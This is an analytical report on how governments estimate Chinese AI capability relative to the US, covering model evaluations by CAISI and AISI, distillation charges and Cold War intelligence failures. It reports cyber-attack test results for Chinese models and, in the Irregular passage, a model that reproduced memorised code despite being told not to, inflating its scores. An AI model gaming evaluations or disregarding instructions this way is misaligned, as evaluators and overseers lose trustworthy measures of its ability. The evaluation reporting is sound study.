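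Compute estimates are more useful for judging scale, because a country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run at once, however well the model was trained. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. That gap is strong evidence of who could put more models to work, but weak evidence of whose best model is better.

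### Testing the models themselves

China's leading developers have released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. American testers can have a new Chinese model running on their own machines within days of its release, whereas a Cold War air force might have waited years for a defector to bring it a rival's newest fighter.

In the US government this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

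*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A computer finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

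To convert test scores into a lag in months, CAISI looked for the earlier American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months, and the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a published set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model for published tests, on purpose or not, and the questions can leak into its training data. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

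Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and ranked it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that people in Silicon Valley praised the model as able to match Opus 4.8 at agentic work. Three weeks after the release, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and clearly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Its hacking skills were closer to the frontier, at about the level of Opus 4.6.

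The details of such a test affect the result. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also used a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. A careless or hostile tester would have underestimated the model. CAISI could also ask American companies to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it measured their models' full ability. A Chinese agency would have to test the same models through the public service with the filters on, and would probably underestimate their hacking ability for that reason alone.

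Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work, and in July it and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests. In the first, the model had to build an attack on a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did it in about 20. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

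An estimate made that July was soon out of date. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same browser flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also took full control of the target program in 4% of another set of tasks, on which GLM-5.2 had failed every time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but NIST's findings were compatible with its results. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. That is also the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which dates from April.

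A model can also score well on a test because it remembers the material, which can make it look more skilled than it is. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without much skill at finding flaws, even with its internet access cut off. Irregular has seen American models do the same, so memory inflates scores on both sides, though not necessarily equally.

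Estimates are just as likely to be too low as too high. Britain's AISI writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it makes no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An army would make that effort and could also retrain the model on its own data.

The biggest gap in this evidence is unreleased models. Analysts can examine weights only if a company chooses to publish them, and companies may publish fewer in future. Alibaba sells access to its large Qwen 4 model but keeps the weights private, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Western analysts would face limits in testing Chinese models similar to those Chinese analysts face in testing American ones.

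### Contracts, patents and research papers

To find out whether an army uses a civilian AI model, which tests of the model cannot show, analysts read what the army and its suppliers publish: calls for bids, contract awards, patent applications, and papers by officers and military engineers.

Recorded Future, a US threat intelligence company, applied this method to China in a 2025 study, *Artificial Eyes*. It concluded that the Chinese military and its contractors had adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work, and had probably bought such systems. The study is good evidence of interest and early adoption, but much weaker evidence of performance. An invention described in a patent application may never have worked, and a call for bids describes what a unit hopes to receive. Researchers also have reasons to exaggerate, and the most sensitive projects presumably stay out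 of public databases.

These documents are most useful when they connect an organisation to a purpose. A laboratory that applies for a patent on sorting intercepted messages shows foreign analysts what problem it is working on and perhaps which model it started from. A later contract for the same function would suggest that the work had moved beyond research. Analysts would still need evidence from exercises or operations to know whether soldiers trust the resulting system.

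### What companies can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers has records of what each account asks for, which no satellite could provide. American companies have used such records to accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

The US government adopted the charge on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through activity they called aggressive, malicious and targeted (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes the technique as a three-part attack in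 which the attacker captures a model's outputs, works out how the model reasons, then trains a different model on the results. A congressional report that November added that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs.

Account records are good evidence that somebody copied outputs on a large scale, and they may reveal which skills the copier lacked. They can't show how much the copying improved the new model, because that depends on training inside the rival's laboratory. Analysts need to know the size of that improvement to estimate China's own ability. If most of a Chinese model's skill came from American outputs, its developer would struggle to overtake the models it copied from, and would fall back if it lost access.

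Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulties now that American companies hide more of their models' reasoning. A slowdown in Chinese progress would support the American claim that distillation explains it. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate the effects of less copying and less computing power.

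Distillation also makes the compute estimates described earlier less reliable. Some of the computation behind a distilled model took place in someone else's data centre, so counting the copier's chips misses it.

An American AI company's account records can also expose a foreign military that uses its model for hacking or planning, but only if the military uses the company's own service. A unit that downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private network, where the developer can't monitor its use. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese military has little reason to use an American service that records its activity.

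### Secret sources and official judgments

Some important facts leave almost no outside evidence: the scores of unreleased models, the purpose of a training run, and an army's opinion of the system it bought. To learn them, a state needs a person inside the organisation or access to its communications. Governments publish very little about such operations. ChinaTalk explained how to estimate China's computing power from public sources, but could only express hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

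A recently leaked transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, describes Huawei's AI systems and DeepSeek's own computing infrastructure in unusual detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* checks the transcript's main technical claims against company disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Intelligence officers have to check inside information from a secret source in the same way. The head of a company knows more than a satellite analyst, but he may have a commercial reason to exaggerate, or be wrong about a supplier's chips.

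Official judgments grew more urgent during 2026. According to Axios, the leaders of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in June that the world was only months away from AI that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. Axios called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

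The most detailed congressional assessment came in November, in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees spent seven months on it, using classified briefings, company documents and closed meetings with federal agencies. They find that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. They also reject the assumption, especially in cybersecurity, that Chinese models remain safely six months behind.

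The committees' main example is Zhipu, a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names. The committees devote one annex to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber branch. A further annex is classified. If a leading civilian developer works closely with the military's hackers, tests of its public models show roughly the least those hackers can do.

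The six-month claim relies heavily on the finding that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That is serious, since Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But GLM-5.3 matched the April frontier only in August, which puts it roughly four months behind, as NIST estimated. Irregular's tests also suggest that it trails. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

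Official assessors have interests too. The committees want Congress to act, and their foreword compares Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment, which cost taxpayers $5 billion to remove. By contrast, NIST had announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek a year earlier, in 2025, with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". Both messages suited the people delivering them, so the scores and methods are a better guide to Chinese capability than the statements that introduce them.

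### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

Estimates of the capability gap published in 2026 ranged from almost none to most of a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

Some estimates compare models' scores on a given day. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence compared a DeepSeek model, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with an Anthropic model, which scored 83.4. Other estimates count how many months passed before a Chinese model matched an American one.

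| Source | Estimated gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Chinese and American models on a general index, 2023 to 2025 |
| CAISI | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects, May 2026 |
| CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models on a general index, from January 2026 |
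| The Straits Times, citing NIST | About 4 months | GLM-5.3, cyber only |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| The Business Times, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% | Best scores on LiveBench, October 2026 |

The percentages are close to useless for a defence ministry. Scores bunch near the top once both countries' models get most questions right. The gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 to Mythos Preview's 95.0 on one set of school mathematics problems, but 21.4 to Mythos Preview's 57.2 at building software attacks. Someone could report almost any gap by choosing the right test. In November, weeks after Bloomberg's 3%, Tom's Hardware quoted a harder and recently revised index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Rankings aren't much steadier. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world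 in July to ninth by mid-September, when it was two months old.

The estimates in months agree fairly well, and suggest that China's best released models are about four to eight months behind, with a smaller gap in hacking than in general ability. Britain's AISI found that the cyber gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. It is less clear whether the gap will keep narrowing. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that it could grow to nine months, but these assume that the new limits on chips and distillation will work.

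A lag of one month also means a larger difference in capability than it used to. If the length of task that a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for software work, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long. The lag between two rivals could stay the same in months while the difference in what they can do kept growing.

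All of these figures compare public release dates, so they leave out the models that companies in either country keep unreleased.

### From a score to a fielded capability

Even if an analyst knew a rival's best model and its exact score, the rival's armed forces might get much less out of the model than the analyst would expect from that score, or in some ways more.

A rival might get less out of a model than its test results suggest, because the tests are easier than war. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms on a real one. The designers had also made sure that the network could be breached. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it initial access, and a military headquarters is a much harder target.

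A model's military usefulness depends on whether it follows instructions as well as on its skill. Help Net Security reports that Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A commander who wants to disable a radar station without cutting power to a hospital needs a system that respects limits. A government that cares less about collateral damage could deploy the same model sooner.

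A rival's forces might get more out of a model than it shows in a test, because tests usually measure a model working alone, while an army can give it to experts. Kumari describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working attack on a browser after eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

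Low prices also allow more attempts. In AISI's tests, a full run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that succeeds once in ten tries, as Kimi K3 did, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries, if the tries are independent. Tries against a real network wouldn't be independent, since the first failure might alert the defenders, but an attacker with hundreds of possible targets could move on to the next one.

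An analyst judging whether an army can use its model for military work other than hacking has to look for units that practise with the system, and for signs that commanders rely on it when an exercise goes badly. Hacking requires the least preparation of this kind. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro had trailed the leading American models in both governments' cyber tests.

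## Why estimates of rivals go wrong

American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. A decade later it expected at least 35 times as many Soviet intercontinental missile launchers as there turned out to be. Historians can see how the analysts reasoned because those estimates have been declassified, while estimates of Chinese AI are still secret. The two mistakes also help explain the failure to expect DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

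### An estimate that was too low: the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1948, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA had told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but most probable in mid-1953. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. (Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, which is too high.)

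The CIA's analysts had started closer to the truth. In October 1946 they expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over the next three years they moved towards the later date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says their projections became more precise but less accurate. The analysts had little evidence, because Soviet scientists no longer discussed the subject openly and the secret police ran the weapons sites, deep inside the country. So they reasoned from what a bomb programme needs and how long the American one had taken.

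Intelligence officers use the term "mirror imaging" for the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own side did. A CIA report of June 1947 is an example. The analysts thought the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one Americans first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test followed 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

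The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, and this turned out to be nearly right for the Soviet Union, which started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. Steury nevertheless argues that American experience was no guide to the Soviet timetable, because the Soviets had spies in the American project and German scientists in the Soviet Union, and knew that a bomb would work. The analysts had the starting date wrong by about six months, which was forgivable, but they then made their estimate much worse by moving their best guess to 1953.

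The analysts moved their estimate largely because of uranium. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. Washington and London had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. The analysts believed these measures were working.

They had good evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Those shipments could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. A source inside the plant later supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a Soviet uranium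 works.

In the June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because they believed the Soviet Union had too little uranium to supply them. They could have concluded instead that their uranium estimate was wrong. It came from prewar geological surveys, and the Soviets were already mining other deposits in the Urals.

Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, trusted geological evidence more than informants' reports. Their office also concentrated on other subjects, and none of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, found that on 20 September 1949 the office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet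 bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and other American scientists were already analysing the fallout.

In 1947 the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, told the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. The system raised 111 false alarms before 3 September 1949, when one of its aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska, collected radioactive dust on its filters. It worked even though the estimate of when the Soviet Union would test a bomb was wrong, because the United States started looking for a test before its analysts expected one.

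### An estimate that was too high: the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building such missiles much faster than the United States, and called the difference the missile gap. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, includes the agency's own history of its estimates. The table compares what the intelligence agencies expected with what the Soviets actually had.

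| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961: majority view | Launchers in 1961: Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963: majority view | Launchers in mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The main mistake was to infer deployment from testing. The Soviets kept testing their first missile, the SS-6, so the analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. The SS-6 flew well but was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its very cold liquid fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

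The Soviet Union also lied about its missile production. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

Organisational interest pushed some estimates higher than others. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat and gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In June 1961 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 550 launchers by mid-1963, and the other two services expected 100 to 200. Bird and Bird think the services had their budgets in mind. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data and had not meant to mislead anyone. Both explanations could be true,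 since people easily believe what suits them. But interest explains only part of the error. In February 1960 the Air Force's figure for 1961 was within the majority's range, and the CIA also overestimated, although it had no missile programme to fund.

The Air Force also reasoned from the worst case. By 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force concluded that everyone was looking in the wrong places. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it would take to build a force of 500 missiles, and worked out that it might need half a million construction workers. They had seen no sign of such an effort. The comparison with American experience correctly suggested that the Soviet Union was not building a force that large, but it couldn't settle the argument because large parts of the country remained unphotographed.

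In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona satellite programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By the summer of 1961 the satellite photographs had settled the dispute over Soviet missile numbers by showing that many suspected sites were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

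The September 1961 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), rested on good coverage of only a little over half of the likely deployment areas. That was enough to rule out hundreds of long-range launchers, because those areas would have contained many of them. The analysts also found about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Soviets had indeed been building missiles in large numbers, but of a kind that could not reach the United States.

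The effect of the error is hard to isolate. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. By the time of McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. Nearly all of these entered service after September 1961, when officials already knew that the missile gap did not exist, so the bad estimate can't be the whole reason for them. McNamara justified them by saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". In another passage, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he admitted that each side's build-up triggers a reaction from the other.

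The dispute over missile numbers was also one reason the United States sent Gary Powers's U-2 over suspected missile sites on 1 May 1960. The Soviets shot it down, which ended U-2 flights over their territory and left analysts with even less evidence until the Corona satellites began returning images.

### Evidence that didn't reach officials: DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the model caught American intelligence agencies "off guard". Senior officials of the outgoing and incoming administrations also said they were surprised.

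Specialists had less reason to be surprised by DeepSeek. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, lists the public signs. Since 2023, Chinese newspapers had been writing admiringly about the company and its ambition to build human-level AI, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles on its work. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, ran China's largest scheme for subsidising computing power, worth up to $34 million a year. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

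The piece acknowledges that it was written with hindsight, and many Chinese start-ups have had flattering press. DeepSeek's own releases were much better evidence. It released a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months before the full model. In a December technical report, it said it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips so that it could legally sell them to China.

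The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and many officials in Washington expected the shortage to keep Chinese companies from becoming leaders in AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin call DeepSeek a strategic shock because it overturned the belief that China couldn't produce globally competitive AI at scale.

The CIA had made much the same mistake about uranium. In both cases officials knew that a rival lacked good material, trusted an export control to keep it that way, and underestimated what the rival could do with worse material. Soviet engineers would surely have preferred richer ore, and Chinese developers still have far less computing power than American ones. But the officials assumed these shortages would stop their rivals, when they only made the work harder.

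How much the agencies knew is still secret. The employees who tried the chatbot evidently knew that it existed, but that doesn't count as a warning by Grabo's standard, because nobody had told policymakers what it meant. The US National Defense University's press published the argument that an advance by some adversary should not have been a surprise (NDU Press, 2026). That's true, but officials can do very little with that expectation unless they know which company will make the advance and when.

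Warner blamed a lack of spying. He said the agencies were doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had penetrated few of its technology companies. Spies inside DeepSeek might have learned the model's release date or how many chips the company had, but anyone could learn that the model was good by trying the preview.

The Cipher Brief's explanation, that intelligence agencies have too little contact with specialists, fits the evidence better. American intelligence officers face bureaucratic hurdles before they can talk to experts at American companies, because their agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. The piece also calls for a bigger intelligence centre for technology and economics. That would help less than making these conversations easier if the people who can judge an AI model still work outside the centre.

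### Which of these errors AI makes more likely

Weak contact between intelligence agencies and technical experts is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In the 1940s the CIA could recruit veterans of the American bomb project, who had already worked for the government. The people who best understand frontier models work for companies, usually for much more than the government pays. Government testers such as CAISI now supply some of that knowledge, but only about models they can access.

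Deception is also easier with AI, at least for a while. Khrushchev had to claim missiles that didn't exist, but an AI company can exaggerate its model's abilities by publishing true scores on tests for which it tuned the model, as DeepSeek may have done with V4 Pro. Testers can correct the exaggeration within weeks if the company publishes the model's weights, but they have no equivalent of the Corona satellites for checking a government's claims about a model that nobody outside has used.

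The same lack of evidence encourages worst-case planning. In 1961 analysts could point out that they had searched half of the likely areas and found almost nothing. A search of half a country's data centres would show how much computing power it has but not whether it has a secret model, because a model is a file that fits on a few disks. It is therefore very hard to refute someone who insists that the rival is hiding a breakthrough.

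Companies, like the armed services, now have an interest in what estimates of rivals conclude. A developer that sells to the government may benefit from a report that China is close behind, and a chip seller may benefit from a report that export controls have failed. Either report could still be right, but people outside the company need to check its findings, as outsiders eventually checked the Air Force's list of suspected sites. The CIA's colleagues had to request that list formally before they could examine it.

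Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as one's own side does, is probably about as strong as before. American developers have had plenty of chips, so American analysts tend to judge a laboratory's capability by how many chips it has. A developer that is short of chips has a reason to find methods that need fewer, so this measure may underestimate what it can do.

### Too little alarm or too much

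An estimate that is too low leaves a state unprepared. In April 1950, after the Soviet nuclear test, a government study called NSC 68 urged a massive rise in military spending. A correct estimate would have given the government a year or more to decide calmly, though it would not have prevented the test, and the government might have wanted much of the spending anyway. Burr adds that the bomb emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. American planners might have taken that risk more seriously if they had expected Stalin to have nuclear weapons in 1950.

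Overestimating a rival can start an arms race that neither side needs. The state buys weapons to match a force that doesn't exist, and its rival sees them and responds. With AI, a government that wrongly believes it is behind may also deploy systems before testing them properly.

Analysts have stronger reasons to avoid underestimating a rival than overestimating one. After the Soviet atomic test, a senator called the CIA's forecast a "very bad mis-estimate", and the agency abolished the responsible office the following year, after it had also failed to foresee the Korean War. In early 1959, the defense secretary told the Senate that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented lower projections in January 1960, senators questioned him harshly about why he had changed the basis of the estimates, though his projections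 were still far too high. An official who remembered both episodes would have learned to err upwards, as American agencies did about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

A government can protect itself against underestimating a rival without adopting a high estimate. The flights that detected the Soviet test are the best example, since they cost little and threatened nobody. For AI, the nearest equivalents are probably fixing software flaws faster and practising how to operate without important networks, which are worth doing whether a rival is two months behind or eight. Deploying an untested weapon because the rival might have one is much harder to justify, and the justification depends on the estimate being right.

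### Can AI improve warning?

Some of these failures look like ones that AI could help prevent. The analysts of 1947 gave too little weight to an awkward fact, and the officials of 2025 missed material that was public but mostly in Chinese or in technical papers. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examines whether current AI could do better. The report was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and draws on recent literature and interviews with officials, academics and companies.

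They found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. The existing tools did different jobs over different periods:

| What the tool predicts | How far ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How unstable a country is | Years | Often tells experts what they know, such as that Niger is riskier than Denmark |
| The result of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Small changes in the data can alter the forecast |
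| Where an event will happen, such as a troop movement | Days to weeks | Covers only a few closely watched areas |

Balakrishnan and colleagues saw two promising uses for AI: tracking many more signs of rising risk than human analysts can, and quickly working out what might happen after a shock, especially in countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect. They did not expect it to predict the day a war would start.

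Wars and coups are hard to predict partly because they are rare and have varied causes. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from an enormous number of ordinary storms, but most datasets on wars and coups hold at most a few hundred cases, and Balakrishnan and colleagues would like tens of thousands. Individual choices also make these events hard to predict. The Arab Spring began after a Tunisian fruit seller, whom no agency would have thought to watch, set himself on fire.

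One proposal is for a large American and British project that would collect and standardise data, then build models to assist analysts, and finally combine everything in one simulation of how conflicts begin. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, is much more doubtful, because he expects the data will often be missing, classified or faked by a rival's AI.

*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) describes how, in 1962, no U-2 flew over Cuba for 38 days while officials argued about the risks. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on precedent and concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, since they had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake. He also points out that governments react to one another's forecasts, whereas acting on a weather forecast doesn't change the weather.

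Both sides agree that AI can help analysts in the short term but will not foresee everything. They disagree about whether more data would fix the problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues are probably right about coups and civil wars, because nobody is systematically hiding the price of bread or the number of protests. Brenner is more convincing about a hostile government planning a secret operation, because that government controls much of the evidence and would learn what its rival's software looks for.

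The finding that no system forecasts reliably dates from April 2025. AI forecasters have become much better since, but this helps mainly with questions that someone has thought to ask. Brenner recalls that in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. An excellent forecaster would have helped them only if it had raised the possibility itself and they had believed it.

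The cases earlier in this section suggest where AI would help with capability intelligence. It could have helped a lot with DeepSeek, since the work was reading thousands of Chinese articles and technical papers, noticing an unusually good laboratory and testing its models. It might have helped with the Soviet bomb by pointing out that one German plant was making at least 70 times as much pure calcium as the United States, though the analysts had noticed that themselves and explained it away. It could have done almost nothing to correct the missile gap estimate before August 1960, because the photographs didn't exist. A system that gave weight to official Soviet statements might even have raised the estimate, as the CIA's analysts did when they believed Khrushchev.

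Agencies also have to get good models into their secure networks. In mid-2025 a British source told The Economist that everyone in the UK's intelligence services had access to a language model cleared for top-secret material. Many American agencies insisted on building their own software around commercial models, which often left them far behind the public versions. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute said the agencies mainly wanted models that invent fewer facts. Analysts save little time if they have to check every sentence against the original, but they may pass a false claim on to a minister if they stop checking.

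## How partners share intelligence on AI

A government that learns something about a rival's AI can give its partners raw reporting, a finished assessment, or the results or methods of a test. Raw reporting is information from a single source, such as an intercepted message, an agent's account of a meeting or a satellite photograph. In a finished assessment, analysts combine many such reports with public material and reach a judgment. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require American officials to write such an assessment of China's AI within 180 days and then every year for three years. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro are test results, and the methods used to produce them include the tasks, software and prompts.

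Partners can check some kinds of shared intelligence much more easily than others. British testers who doubt an American score for an open-weight model can download the model and run the test again. If the Americans share an intercepted message, the British can't repeat the interception, so they have to trust the agency that made it. A partner that receives an assessment can follow the argument but may never see the reports behind it.

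### From an intercept to a minister

Suppose the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts a message from an engineer at a Chinese laboratory. The engineer gives an unreleased model's score on a hacking test and says a military unit will receive the model in the spring. The steps that follow are standard practice.

NSA analysts translate the message, write a report and classify it by how much damage its disclosure would do. They also mark which foreigners may read it. The marking NOFORN keeps a report from all foreign governments, while REL TO is followed by a list of the countries that may see it. If the analysts choose NOFORN out of caution, the British won't see the report until someone in Washington reviews the decision.

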